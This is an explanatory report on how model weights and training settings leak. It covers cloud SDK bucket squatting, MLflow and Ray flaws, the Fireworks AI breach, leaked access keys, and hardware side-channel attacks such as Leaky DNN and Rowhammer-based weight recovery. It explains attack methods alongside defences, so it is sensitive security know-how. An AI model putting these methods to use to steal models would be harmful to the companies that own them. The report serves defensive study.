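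Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommend adding a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, which gives each customer a separate operating system. A host also has to keep shared passwords and cluster credentials off the machines that run customers' code, or one escape can still expose every customer.

In ModeLeak, the malicious model and the stolen ones belonged to the same customer, so separating customers would not have prevented the attack. Unit 42 advises companies to keep testing and production apart and to let very few people deploy models to a project that holds sensitive ones. A company can try a model from a public repository in an empty project, so that there is nothing to steal if the model is malicious.

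## Leaks through development tools: the Vertex AI software kit and experiment trackers

Developers usually work with a cloud platform through a software kit, a library that their programs call to upload data, start training and deploy models. On June 16, 2026, Unit 42 reported a flaw in Google's Python kit for Vertex AI that could send a customer's model to a stranger. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) showed that the stranger needed only their own Google Cloud project and the customer's project ID, which is often public.

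### An upload to the wrong bucket

When a developer uploaded a model, the kit first copied the files to a bucket for temporary storage, and Google's platform read them from there. Developers could choose this bucket. If they didn't, the kit built a name from the project ID, a fixed phrase and the region. It then checked whether a bucket with that name existed, and created one if it didn't.

No two buckets in Google Cloud can have the same name, so an existing bucket might belong to anyone. The kit never checked who owned it. A stranger could work out the name, create the bucket first and open it to every Google Cloud identity. The customer's next upload would then go there without warning.

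The attack worked only if the customer relied on the default name and didn't yet have a default bucket in that region. A project that had already uploaded models this way was safe, because its own bucket already had the name. New projects were exposed, as were older ones starting work in a new region.

Hadad focuses on what an attacker could do by replacing the model. In the test, a program in the attacker's project swapped the file 1.4 seconds after the upload, about a second before Google's platform read it. When the customer deployed the model, the replacement ran the attacker's code and sent out a token that gave access to other models in the same tenant project, including one with all its trained weights.

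An attacker who only wanted the uploaded model didn't need to replace its files. The parameters leaked as soon as the upload to the attacker's bucket finished, whether or not the customer ever deployed the model. The attacker had no need to copy them quickly. The platform would still load the genuine files, so the customer would have little reason to suspect anything.

Such a file can also contain training hyperparameters. Hadad's test used a joblib file, a variant of pickle that is common for models made with the Python library scikit-learn. Scikit-learn keeps a model's settings and weights in the same object. If someone used it to train the earlier one-weight ridge regression, the file would contain both λ = 3 and the weight of 0.875, and a thief could read λ without Wang and Gong's calculation.

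Hadad found the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 and reported it on March 5, 2026. Google added a random string to the bucket's name in version 1.144.0, released on March 31, and an ownership check in version 1.148.0, released on April 15. Unit 42 saw no real attacks, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Customers have to install the fix themselves, because the kit runs in their own notebooks and training pipelines. They could easily have missed it, because Google's changelog described the first change only as making bucket names "less predictable", and Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* has no entry for the flaw. Hadad also advises customers to specify their own storage location for uploads, which protects them even if an old version of the kit is still running somewhere.

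The bulletins do list a similar flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, Google's tool for recording training runs. *CVE-2026-2473 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, says versions from 1.21.0 up to 1.133.0 also used predictable bucket names, which allowed outsiders to steal or alter models. Google had fixed this one by February 20 and told customers they didn't need to do anything.

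### What a run record contains

Experiment trackers record which settings produced which model, so that someone who tries 60 combinations can look this up afterwards. MLflow is an open-source tracker that many companies run on their own servers, while most users of Weights & Biases rely on the service its maker hosts. TensorBoard, which began as part of Google's TensorFlow library, displays training logs.

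If the company from the first section tracked its fine-tuning job, the record might look like this (the values are made up):

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0002 |
| Schedule | Rises for 100 steps, then falls steadily to zero |
| Batch size | 32 |
| Optimiser and weight decay | AdamW, 0.01 |
| Loss, every ten steps | 2.31 at the start, 0.87 at the end |
| Code version | A reference to the company's private code |
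| Checkpoint path | A folder in the company's bucket |

MLflow calls the settings in such a record "parameters", so a report that an MLflow server leaked a model's parameters may not mean that anyone got its weights.

An outsider who opens this record sees the exact values that attacks on finished models could only estimate. It gives the batch size, which Oh and colleagues got right only about half the time, and the learning rate, which they didn't try to infer. A tracker also keeps the unsuccessful runs. From all 60 runs, a competitor can see which settings matter, which ones made training fail and how much accuracy the best combination gained over the second best, hardly any of which can be found in the finished model.

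TensorBoard logs often contain less. Stanford's *Secure TensorBoard sessions with Sherlock OnDemand* (2019), a notice from the university's computing centre, describes displays of loss and accuracy, diagrams of the model, and histograms of its weights. Even these reveal a good deal about how the model was trained, because Zhang and colleagues worked from loss curves, and a histogram shows roughly the layer statistics that Eilertsen and colleagues used. Many developers also plot the learning rate, so an outsider doesn't need to infer it.

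A checkpoint path is of little use to an outsider who can't read the company's bucket. But an MLflow server can use its own credentials to fetch stored files for its users, so someone who can open the tracker's web page may be able to download the models. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* notes that these servers also hold credentials for a database and often for the machines that train and serve the models.

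### Settings inside checkpoints and model cards

A company that restricts access to its experiment tracker can still publish the same settings with the model. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training neural networks, stores an optimiser's settings together with its internal state, so a checkpoint that allows training to resume usually contains the learning rate and weight decay. Even if a schedule has reduced the learning rate to zero by the end of training, the checkpoint typically still contains the initial value.

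Hugging Face's Trainer, a common program for fine-tuning, saves more. It stores the weights alongside one file with all the settings it received and another with the loss and learning rate at regular intervals. It can also generate a model card, a page describing the model to its users, which lists the learning rate, batch size, random seed, optimiser, schedule and number of passes through the data, followed by a table of results. A developer who uploads the whole folder publishes all of this, perhaps without opening any of the files.

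The safetensors format, which protects people from malicious code in model files, doesn't prevent this. Its header can hold free text, and some programs write their settings there. One popular program for training image adapters, kohya-ss's sd-scripts, records the learning rate and the number of training images by default. Someone with an adapter made by this program may be able to read the number of training images in the header, which Salama and colleagues had to estimate from the weights.

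The company can easily remove this information before release by publishing the final weights and the few files needed to run the model, leaving out the optimiser's state, clearing the header and editing the card. Leaving out the optimiser's state also makes the release smaller, because AdamW keeps two extra numbers for every weight, which can make a full checkpoint about three times as large as the model.

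Publishing several checkpoints can still reveal settings. In the one-weight example with λ = 3, the weight went from 0.7 to 0.84 in one step. Someone with the training data can calculate that the slope at 0.7 was −2.8, then divide the weight's change of 0.14 by 2.8 to get the learning rate of 0.05. This would be much harder with a real model, whose checkpoints are usually hundreds of steps apart.

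Whether to remove the settings depends on why the company is releasing the model. Researchers need them to repeat or check the work, and a university would normally want them on the card. A company that publishes the weights has already given away the more valuable part. Removing the settings makes most sense for a company that sells or licenses copies of a model and plans to train better versions with the same recipe.

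### Tools open to the internet

Many AI tools have no login because their developers expected people to use them on a private network. *InferD* (2026), a paper on decoy AI servers, gives the example of Ollama, a program for running language models. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but the documented setup for several users makes it accept connections from every network the machine is on. TensorBoard had no user accounts or access control in 2019, and according to Stanford's notice, there was no plan to add any.

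*InferD* cites a count of 320,102 language-model services that anyone on the internet could reach, many of them without authentication or encryption. The count comes from *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), which also found that outsiders could often list or load models in eight of the 13 software frameworks it compared. Most of the 320,102 services exist to answer prompts, so the count is of little use for estimating how many training records are exposed.

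The evidence about development tools is less precise. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* reported that a security researcher had found thousands of machine-learning tools open to the internet, including some belonging to large technology companies. The researcher said the exposed data could include models, training data and hyperparameters, but an open tool doesn't necessarily contain all of these.

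Intruders can find an open tool quickly. HiddenLayer, a security company, ran a decoy that asked visitors for a username but no password. Three scanning programs probed it between 7:00 and 7:30 one morning, and by 7:50 somebody had logged in.

### Flaws in MLflow's access controls

MLflow's login is optional, and in 2026 researchers found several ways around it or past the permissions behind it.

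| Flaw | Who could use it | What it exposed | Versions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2652 | Anyone who could reach certain servers with the login switched on | Jobs and their results | Up to 3.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-64849 | Anyone who could reach a default server | The server's cloud credentials | Before 3.15.0 |
| CVE-2026-2734 | Any logged-in user | Details of every registered model version | Up to 3.9.0 |
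| CVE-2026-69148 | Any logged-in user | Files from other users' runs | Before 3.15.0 |

The MLflow flaw is the most direct of these routes to a model's parameters. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69148* (2026) explains that MLflow let users register a new model version by pointing to files from an earlier run. It checked that the files were inside that run's folder but not that the user had permission to read them. Someone could therefore register a colleague's model as their own and download it. Google's kit had a very similar fault, since it also checked a storage location but not who owned it.

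INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2734* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a smaller leak that let any logged-in user list all the registered models. This matters most where one server holds work for several clients, because even a model's name may reveal what a client is building.

CVE-2026-2652 affected MLflow servers whose administrators had turned on the login. The part of the server that accepts jobs and reports on them still did not require a password. MLflow's developers released a fix on February 20, 2026, but the public notice appeared only on May 15. CrowdSec recorded the first attack on July 20 and counted 352 attempts from 129 internet addresses over 17 days.

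CrowdSec classified 79% of these attempts as trying to take over the machine and only 5% as trying to steal data, which suggests most attackers had little interest in the models. But an intruder who takes over the server also gets its credentials for fetching model files, so a takeover can lead to theft later.

Attackers used CVE-2026-64849, a flaw in MLflow, to target credentials directly. The default server did not require a login for requests that made it contact other addresses and return the replies. According to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, attackers used the flaw to reach the metadata service, the same internal source of credentials that Wiz had used at Hugging Face. Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026) dates the disclosure to August 2. The flaw received its CVE number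 on August 17, and attacks began within hours.

### ShadowRay

The largest known attacks on AI development tools targeted Ray, a library for spreading computation over many machines. Users can submit any program as a job through Ray's dashboard, and Ray didn't check who was submitting it. Anyone who could reach the dashboard could therefore run code on the whole cluster and read whatever its jobs could read. The attacks exploited this behavior, which Ray's maker regards as a feature.

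Researchers reported this flaw and four others to Ray's developer, Anyscale, in late 2023. Anyscale fixed the other four but disputed this one, because Ray is designed to run code and Anyscale advises users in its documentation to keep it on a closed network. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, published in March 2024, named it ShadowRay and reported hundreds of compromised clusters. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024.

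Most of the intruders were mining cryptocurrency. Renting a single machine with powerful graphics processors from Amazon could cost up to $858,480 a year, so free use was valuable. But the clusters also contained models, training data, database passwords and Hugging Face access tokens, some of which allowed the holder to overwrite existing models. Many machines kept a history of typed commands. Developers often put the learning rate and batch size in the command that starts training, so this history could have revealed those settings even without a tracker.

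In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported a second campaign in November 2025. They counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first report. The growth is uncertain, because some of the servers were decoys and one of their captions describes a tenfold increase, which would imply over 20,000 before. They also didn't say how many servers were actually open to attack.

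One of the compromised servers in this campaign had access to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's source code, models and data sets. On other servers, Lumelsky and Elbaz found files of model weights that intruders "could steal". They confirmed that attackers had taken database credentials, but neither of Oligo's reports shows anyone copying a model. Theft is harder to notice than mining, though, because copying a file takes minutes and leaves the processors almost idle. The miners in the second campaign used up to about 60% of a machine's processors, even though they were limiting their use to avoid attention.

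### Logins and private networks

Ray has to run whatever code its users submit, as Anyscale says, but it could refuse code from strangers. Jupyter, a notebook program that also runs users' code, has required a token or password by default since 2016. Anyscale told users it planned to add authorisation later, because the change was complicated and might break existing systems. In October 2026, *InferD* still described Ray's dashboard as unauthenticated by design.

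Users might have secured Ray themselves if they had known they needed to. Oligo found that some published Ray setup templates made the dashboard listen on every network, and that the experts it consulted hadn't heard of the problem. Many security scanners ignore disputed flaws, so a company could scan its cluster and get no warning. Requiring a login by default would protect users who never read the documentation.

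Until then, Oligo advises companies to put Ray behind a firewall, and to add a separate login in front of the dashboard if people need to reach it from outside. CrowdSec gives similar advice for MLflow and also recommends limiting the server's own credentials to the storage and databases it needs. A private network would have kept outsiders from exploiting the first two MLflow flaws in the table and from reaching any of the Ray clusters in Oligo's reports.

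Network isolation, which the engineers at Replicate had also relied on, would not have stopped a logged-in colleague from downloading someone else's model, and it offers little protection once an intruder is inside. A company with several teams or clients on one tracker therefore needs separate permissions for each run or a separate server for each group. Separate servers are more work to maintain, but they seem the safer choice for models that must be kept from other clients, given how many permission checks MLflow turned out to be missing in 2026.

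## Stolen credentials at a model host: Fireworks AI, 2026

Fireworks AI runs open language models for more than 10,000 customers and trains models on their data. In October 2026, intruders got into its systems twice and reached customers' keys, data sets and some model weights. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), they used valid internal credentials the first time, and Fireworks has not said how they got them. Hugging Face, another model host, reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and several service credentials that July (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

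### The sequence of events

The dates below come from David; Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026); 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), on the Chinese technology site DoNews; and notices by two customers, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* and Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6 | Fireworks finds that someone is misusing its internal credentials |
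| October 7 | An intruder uses stolen credentials to read data belonging to Uber |
| October 9 | Fireworks publishes its first notice; Uber learns of the breach and cuts its connections |
| October 23 | An outside cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' research machines has a breach |
| October 24 | Intruders use that breach to reach Fireworks' development machines |
| October 29 | An altered programming tool appears in the extension store of Cursor, which makes a code editor |
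| November 2 | Fireworks tells Notion, which makes office software, that intruders reached some of its data |
| November 9 | Fireworks publishes a much wider disclosure |

The credentials misused on October 6 gave access to the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts. These variables are settings a program receives when it starts, and customers had stored API keys and tokens for other services in them. Fireworks said in its first notice that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the prompts and answers passing through its service).

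On October 24 the intruders ran their own program on the development machines, which Fireworks said "led to additional customer data impact". 杨 reports that Fireworks detected this the same day and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since October 25.

Customers learned in stages what data had been stolen. On November 2, the only affected data Notion knew about was synthetic test data. On November 6, Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and on November 8 it confirmed the final data set, which contained chat transcripts. By then Notion had disconnected from Fireworks and deleted everything it stored there, but that did not affect the copies already taken. A host's early statement that it has no evidence of theft is weak reassurance, because the host may not have finished reading its logs.

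### What the intruders reached

The losses included invoices, balances, usage records, and the names and descriptions of customers' resources, but not card numbers, which Fireworks doesn't store. For a limited set of accounts, they also included "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to the company, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨's list doesn't mention training hyperparameters, although datasets and partly trained models would often be stored near the settings of the job that used them.

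Reports disagree about which intrusion exposed the models. Claims Journal attributes the quoted losses to the early October intrusion and cites an unnamed source who said the later one involved tens of thousands of files. Greig seems to link the datasets to the second intrusion, and 杨 describes the second as the larger leak of customer data. If the models were taken in early October, the stolen credentials gave access to far more than Fireworks first thought, but if they were taken on October 24, development machines held customers' models or could fetch them.

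The meaning of "incomplete" is also unclear. 杨 takes it to mean unfinished, so the intruders would have had checkpoints from training still under way. These can be nearly as good as the final model. In the earlier one-weight example, the weight was 0.868 after three steps and would have ended at 0.875, a difference of less than 1%.

The word could also mean that the intruders copied only some of the files. Large models are usually stored in several files, each holding some of the layers. A thief with 12 files out of 16 might have three quarters of the weights and still be unable to run the model, because each layer needs the output of the one before. But Fireworks specialises in open models, so many of its customers' models are probably fine-tuned versions of public ones. A thief who stole part of a fine-tuned model could take the missing layers from the public version and might keep part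 of what the fine-tuning added.

### Thieves who wanted something to resell

Fireworks linked the attack to a criminal group that steals access to language models and sells it, a practice known as LLMjacking. The reseller runs a service that forwards its customers' prompts with a stolen key, and it can charge very little because the key's owner gets the bill. According to Greig, investigators at Google and its security company Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victims cut off access.

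The first intrusion fits this motive well. Evaluation jobs often use another company's model to grade the answers of the model being tested, so their environment variables are a good place to find keys for expensive models. The motive for the second is less certain. Claims Journal reports that Fireworks had evidence linking a criminal group to the early October incident but gave no information about who was behind the later one.

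Resellers have little obvious use for a customer's weights. Running a stolen model takes costly hardware, and few people would pay for one company's customer-service model when they could buy cheap access to a leading one. But an intruder collecting keys may copy whatever else is in the same storage and look through it later. Google's investigators also found that some groups specialise in breaking in, then hand over to others who sell the access. A company can therefore lose a model that seems not worth stealing, and the weights may change hands several times before reaching someone who wants them.

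Resale tends to draw attention because it raises the bill within hours, while a thief who only copies files leaves no such sign. The same difference existed between mining and theft on Ray clusters.

### From training data to more credentials

The intruder also obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy data from a storage bucket of agent traces. These traces are records of a coding assistant's work that were cleared for use in training. The bucket was read-only, which prevents tampering but not copying.

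A small number of the traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. The intruder used them to get into several of Cursor's business tools, and from there into archived source code, support conversations and further credentials. One of the further credentials let the intruder put altered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on the server behind Cursor's extension store. The altered copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one.

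Cursor says the attacker never reached the system it uses to ship its editor. The traces were mostly from 2025, so Cursor might have stopped the attack by deleting those it no longer needed or by scanning them for keys before sharing them. Removing keys and passwords is an easy precaution for any training data, because models rarely need to learn them.

### What Fireworks and its customers changed

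杨 gives the fullest account of the repairs. Fireworks revoked or replaced the affected credentials and service accounts, removed unnecessary permissions and blocked the route intruders could use to create new credentials. It restricted access to its storage and analysis systems, tightened its internal network and improved its logs. It also suspended self-service uploads and downloads of datasets for training and batch jobs, and moved some training to an isolated environment with extra storage and network protections.

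The suspension inconvenienced customers but closed a route that an intruder with a customer's credentials could have used to fetch training data in bulk. The benefit of the other changes depends on details Fireworks has not published, such as which identities can still read model files.

Fireworks also stressed that its inference service keeps no prompts or answers by default, and that it had no evidence that any were stolen. Not storing conversations helps protect them, but a host can't protect weights this way because it has to store a model to run it. The default also didn't protect Notion's transcripts, which were in a data set.

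Cursor moved all its inference away from Fireworks, deactivated the key and replaced the credentials used across its internal systems. It also restricted the networks from which its credentials work, where service providers allowed it.

### Access keys in public code

Attackers can get some keys without breaking in, because developers publish them by accident. A programmer might paste a key into a notebook to test something, then upload the notebook to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. GitHub keeps earlier versions of each file, so deleting the key from the notebook doesn't help much, and the owner has to revoke it.

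In November 2025, Wiz published a study of 50 leading private AI companies from a Forbes list. It found verified leaks of secrets at 65% of them. Besides the companies' current code, Wiz searched deleted copies of projects and employees' personal pages, where ordinary scans often miss keys.

That percentage is a poor estimate of how many models leaked, because it covers keys of every kind and Wiz didn't count how many of them opened private models or training records. In the clearest case, an unnamed company's Hugging Face token gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz also found keys to the experiment tracker Weights & Biases that exposed training data for many private models. Such keys may also expose the models' learning rates.

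One token could give access to 1,000 models because it covered the whole organisation. Hugging Face lets users limit a token to particular models, and a program that needs only one model should have a token limited to that model. Companies also need a working address for security reports, since almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the affected company or got no reply.

### Leaks by people with permission

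Before these thefts, the best-known leaks of language-model weights came from people who had received the weights legitimately. Meta gave its first LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. The weights were the main thing Meta had held back, since it had already published the learning rate and batch size in its paper.

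In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model built on Meta's Llama 2, and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The uploaded weights were quantised, or rounded to save space, to about five bits each or fewer. Outsiders did not obtain the exact parameters, but the rounded ones worked well enough for people to run the model and build on it.

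Mensch said the leaked copy also carried a watermark. If each customer's copy has a different watermark, the developer can find out who leaked it, which may discourage others from leaking but doesn't restore the developer's control of the model.

Both leaks gave outsiders a complete, working model, and no one has shown that this much came out of Fireworks. The leaker only had to upload the files. Better credentials would hardly have helped, because the recipients were supposed to have the files. Keeping the weights on a server and giving customers only a prediction API avoids this kind of leak, but it makes the server's credentials much more important.

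### Credentials that expire

A traditional access key works until somebody revokes it. A short-lived credential expires automatically, often within an hour, and a program gets a new one by proving its identity again. A copy of such a credential left in an old notebook or a training trace no longer works by the time a stranger finds it. Using short-lived credentials would have made most of the leaked keys in Wiz's study useless, and probably those in Cursor's traces too.

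One-hour credentials might also have helped Uber. The intruder read Uber's data on October 7, the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse, and Uber cut the connections two days later. A one-hour credential copied on October 6 would have expired before the intruder read the data. But an intruder who controlled the program that requests new credentials could have kept requesting them, and Fireworks hasn't said how much the intruder controlled.

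Short credential lifetimes protect better against resale of access than against theft of weights, because a reseller needs access for days, while weights can be stolen in one download. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 19 minutes. A 200-megabyte adapter takes less than two seconds and is small enough that even a limit on outgoing data might not catch it.

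Cursor now restricts where its credentials work, which partly closes this gap. Even a new key is useless on a thief's own computer if it works only from Fireworks' network, but it still works for someone inside that network. The restriction might have protected Cursor's bucket if the intruder used the key from elsewhere. Use from inside the network is hard to notice. According to David's summary of Uber's notice, the intruder used valid credentials in an environment built for the vendor, and Uber's alerts never fired.

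### Separate development and customer systems

Engineers try out unfinished software on development machines, often under looser rules than on the machines that serve customers. When the two are separated, development machines hold no customer data or credentials for customer systems, so an intruder there should find only test data and public models.

This defence best fits the October 24 incident. The intruders came through an outside provider, so Fireworks may have been unable to stop the initial breach, but it could control what the provider's machines were able to reach. With strict separation, the breach should not have exposed customers' data. When engineers need a customer's model to find out why it is slow or gives strange answers, they could request temporary access to that model alone, with the customer's approval.

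Separating development machines would not have prevented the first intrusion, on October 6, because evaluation jobs are part of the service that customers use. If the incomplete models were taken in that intrusion, separation would not have protected them.

### Encryption keys held by the customer

A host can encrypt each customer's weights with a key the customer controls, so the stored files are unreadable on their own. Whenever the host loads the model, its program sends an unlock request to the customer's key service, and the customer can log or refuse each request.

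Encryption protects against someone who copies stored files but can't use the key. On October 24, encrypted models would have been useless to intruders on a development machine, provided the machine had no permission to request decryption. The encryption would have had to cover checkpoints as well as finished models, since "incomplete models" may refer to checkpoints.

The intruders already had internal credentials on October 6. If those credentials belonged to an identity that loads models, the customer's key service would have decrypted the weights for the intruders as it does for the host, and the request would have looked normal. Encrypting the weights also would not have protected the API keys, because an evaluation job has to read the keys in plaintext to use them.

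Customer-held keys are still useful after a breach, because a customer can withdraw the key at once without waiting for the host to find every stolen credential. Uber or Notion could have done this on the day they heard from Fireworks, but it would have shut down any model that depended on the key. The intruders would also have kept anything they had already decrypted.

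## Spying on training through shared hardware

A spy who uses a side channel needs only an ordinary account and a program running on the same machine as the target, whereas the intruders at Fireworks had credentials that opened its files. Even when the cloud keeps the two programs' files and memory strictly apart, they share hardware, so each slightly changes how fast the other runs.

### How one program affects another

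A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is much faster than the main one. When one program fills part of the cache, it pushes out whatever another program had there, and the second program has to fetch its data again. A spying program can therefore fill the cache, wait a moment and time its own reads. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the other program used.

GPUs, the chips that do most training, normally run programs in turns, so a spy program can measure how long it waited for its turn. Power use also leaks information, because heavy arithmetic uses more energy and many processors have a built-in meter that software can read. Memory chips leak information too, because rapid use of one row of cells can disturb the rows next to it.

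Neural networks leave an unusually clear pattern in these measurements. A typical image network runs the same layers in the same order for every batch, and each layer does the same amount of arithmetic every time, whereas a word processor's activity depends on its user. Training repeats this sequence thousands of times, so a spy who misses a layer in one step can look for it again in the next.

These channels usually leak the model's shape rather than its weights, which hardly affect the pattern of timing and memory access. Multiplying by 0.3 takes as long as multiplying by 0.7 and uses the same places in memory. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) gave this as the reason nobody had yet read detailed weights through such channels.

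### Leaky DNN: watching a model train

NVIDIA's GPUs have performance counters, running totals of events such as memory reads, which help developers find out why a program is slow. In 2018, Naghibijouybari, Neupane, Qian and Abu-Ghazaleh showed in *Rendered Insecure* that a program could use these counters to spy on another program on the same GPU. Among other things, they worked out the number of units in a small network. NVIDIA responded by restricting the counters to administrators.

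Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2020) got around this restriction in *Leaky DNN*, the best-known attack on a model during training. The attacker and the victim had separate virtual machines that shared one GPU. Customers have administrator rights on their own virtual machines, so the attacker installed an older NVIDIA driver that lacked the restriction.

According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the attack relied on the delay that occurs when the GPU switches between programs and has to save one program's state and restore the other's. This delay depends on what the victim was doing, and the spy used the counters to record it. Many layers finish too quickly to measure this way, so the attacker ran several small spy programs at once, which slowed the victim down and spread each layer over more readings.

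To interpret the readings, Wei and colleagues first labelled them using a profiler, which records the operation a training program is carrying out at each moment. They then used the labelled readings to train LSTMs, a type of neural network for sequences, to recognise convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers. Other LSTMs estimated the number of units in a layer and the number, size and spacing of its filters. A final step corrected unlikely results using common design rules, such as that a pooling layer usually follows a convolutional one.

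The victims were a plain fully connected network and two image networks, ZFNet and VGG16. According to the survey, the attack reconstructed both image networks with high precision. The correction step probably helped a great deal, because both are famous designs that follow the usual rules closely. An unusual network would be harder to reconstruct.

Nearly everything on that list is an architectural hyperparameter, but a spy who watches training could in principle learn a few training hyperparameters too. One is batch size, because a layer with 1,000 inputs multiplies a table of 32 × 1,000 numbers for a batch of 32 and one of 64 × 1,000 for a batch of 64. Another is the optimiser, because some optimisers move more data than others. For each weight, plain gradient descent makes three memory transfers, reading the weight and its slope and writing the new weight. AdamW makes seven, because it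 also reads and writes the two extra numbers it keeps for every weight. A spy could also count the steps to learn how long training lasted.

The learning rate and the regularisation strength λ leave almost no trace on shared hardware, because multiplying by 0.01 takes no longer than multiplying by 0.001. Someone who wants those values would learn much more from a log or a checkpoint.

### A version without counters

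Six years later, in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues spied on training using only the timing functions available to any GPU program. They found that the GPU limits how long a program's turn can last but a program can finish early, so the length of the victim's turns reveals how busy it is.

The spy measures the victim's turn on the GPU by running an empty loop that needs slightly more than one of the spy's own turns to finish. Suppose each turn is limited to 2 milliseconds and the loop needs 3 milliseconds of GPU time. The GPU has to interrupt the loop once to let the victim run. If the loop takes 4.4 milliseconds from start to finish, the victim's turn lasted 1.4 milliseconds.

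Kim and colleagues recorded these turns while 20 different image networks trained, and taught a classifier to tell the networks apart. On three consumer GPUs, it reached an average F1 score of 94.4%. (F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases that the classifier catches.) A real attacker wouldn't have the victim's data, but the classifier still scored 94.0% when the victim trained on images the attacker had never used.

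Other programs on the GPU made the attack less reliable. The average score was 85.9% when the amount of background work was the same during the attacker's preparation and the attack itself. When the amount differed, the score fell to 67.7% on average and 50.2% in the worst case, still far better than guessing among 20 networks. An attacker can often use a standard tool to check how busy the GPU is and prepare accordingly.

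This method reveals less than Leaky DNN did. An attacker can use it to identify which well-known network the victim is probably training, but not to work out the layers of a network the attacker has never seen.

### Working out a model's shape from a processor

Two other attacks work on ordinary processors, which cloud providers offer as a cheaper way to run trained models. Both collect information while a model answers queries.

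*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) shows how a spy can estimate the sizes of a network's matrices, or tables of numbers. A network's computation is mostly multiplying these matrices, and nearly all programs use one of a few standard libraries for this. The libraries split large matrices into blocks of a known size, and a spy who watches the cache can count how often their routines run. If a library handles 100 rows at a time and the spy counts six rounds, the matrix has between 501 and 600 rows.

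The dimensions then give the layer's settings. In the survey's example, the filters of a convolutional layer form a 64 × 576 matrix, and the layer's input has 64 channels. Each filter therefore has 576/64 = 9 numbers per channel, so it measures 3 × 3. Neighbouring layers must also have compatible dimensions, which rules out many of the remaining possibilities.

For VGG-16, this reduced the number of possible architectures from 5.4 trillion to 16. For ResNet-50, a deeper network with connections that skip layers, it reduced the number from about 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512. An attacker could train all 16 candidates for VGG-16 and keep the best, but training 512 would be expensive.

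*DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used the processor's energy meter, which gave only 1,000 readings a second, too few to show clear boundaries between layers. The researchers overcame this by training neural networks on 50,000 energy recordings from 10,000 network architectures to divide a recording into layers and identify each one.

The energy a layer uses also helps to determine its size, because it grows roughly in proportion to the number of multiplications. In a convolutional layer that applies 3 × 3 filters to an image of 56 × 56 points with 64 channels, each filter needs 56 × 56 × 9 × 64 multiplications, or about 1.8 million. If the energy used corresponds to about 231 million multiplications, the layer has 128 filters.

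Gao and colleagues tested this on 1,152 architectures that the attacker's networks hadn't seen, including the 152-layer ResNet152. From one recording of each model, the attack recovered the sequence of layers with 99.75% accuracy and the layers' settings with an average F1 score of 99.6%. The architectures all came from common families, however, so these results give little indication of how well the attack would work on an original design. The processor's clock speed, which changes with its workload, gave similar results.

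None of this reveals the model's weights, but it can make them easier to obtain. The method Carlini and colleagues used to recover ReLU networks exactly required the attacker to already know the architecture. Duddu and Rao note that an attacker who only wants a functional copy can also use the architecture, by training a network with the same structure on the target's outputs.

For many companies, the architecture isn't worth protecting. Rakin, who worked on DeepSteal, writes on the blog Computer Architecture Today that most practical applications use a version of an existing model such as Llama. Identifying the architecture then just means recognising which existing model was used. A spy who watched the customer-service model from the first section would learn the name of a base model that anyone can download.

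### Attacks that reach the data

Rakin and colleagues obtained bits of a model's weights by exploiting Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips. Repeatedly reading a row of memory cells can make bits in the next row flip between 0 and 1. Whether a bit flips depends partly on the bits beside it. The attacker therefore places their own data next to the victim's, causes flips in it, and infers the victim's bits from which bits flipped, without reading the victim's memory.

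Recovering every bit of a large model this way would be impractical, but some bits are much more useful than others. An eight-bit weight can be any whole number from −128 to 127. If its first bit is 0, the weight lies between 0 and 127. If its first bit is 0 and its second is 1, it lies between 64 and 127, so knowing two of the eight bits rules out three quarters of the possible values.

Rakin and colleagues then trained a copy of the model, using a penalty to keep its weights near the middle of the ranges they had found. On a standard collection of small images, some of the copies were more than 90% accurate. Adversarial examples made with the copies fooled the originals almost as well as examples made with the true weights.

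The copying stage depends on knowing the architecture and having some of the training data. Rakin acknowledges in the post that having this data may be unrealistic in a cloud where customers' data stays private. Rakin also concludes that no existing side channel can reliably recover the parameters of models with billions of weights, and suggests that attackers will more likely look for coarser information, such as the signs of weights or how many are zero.

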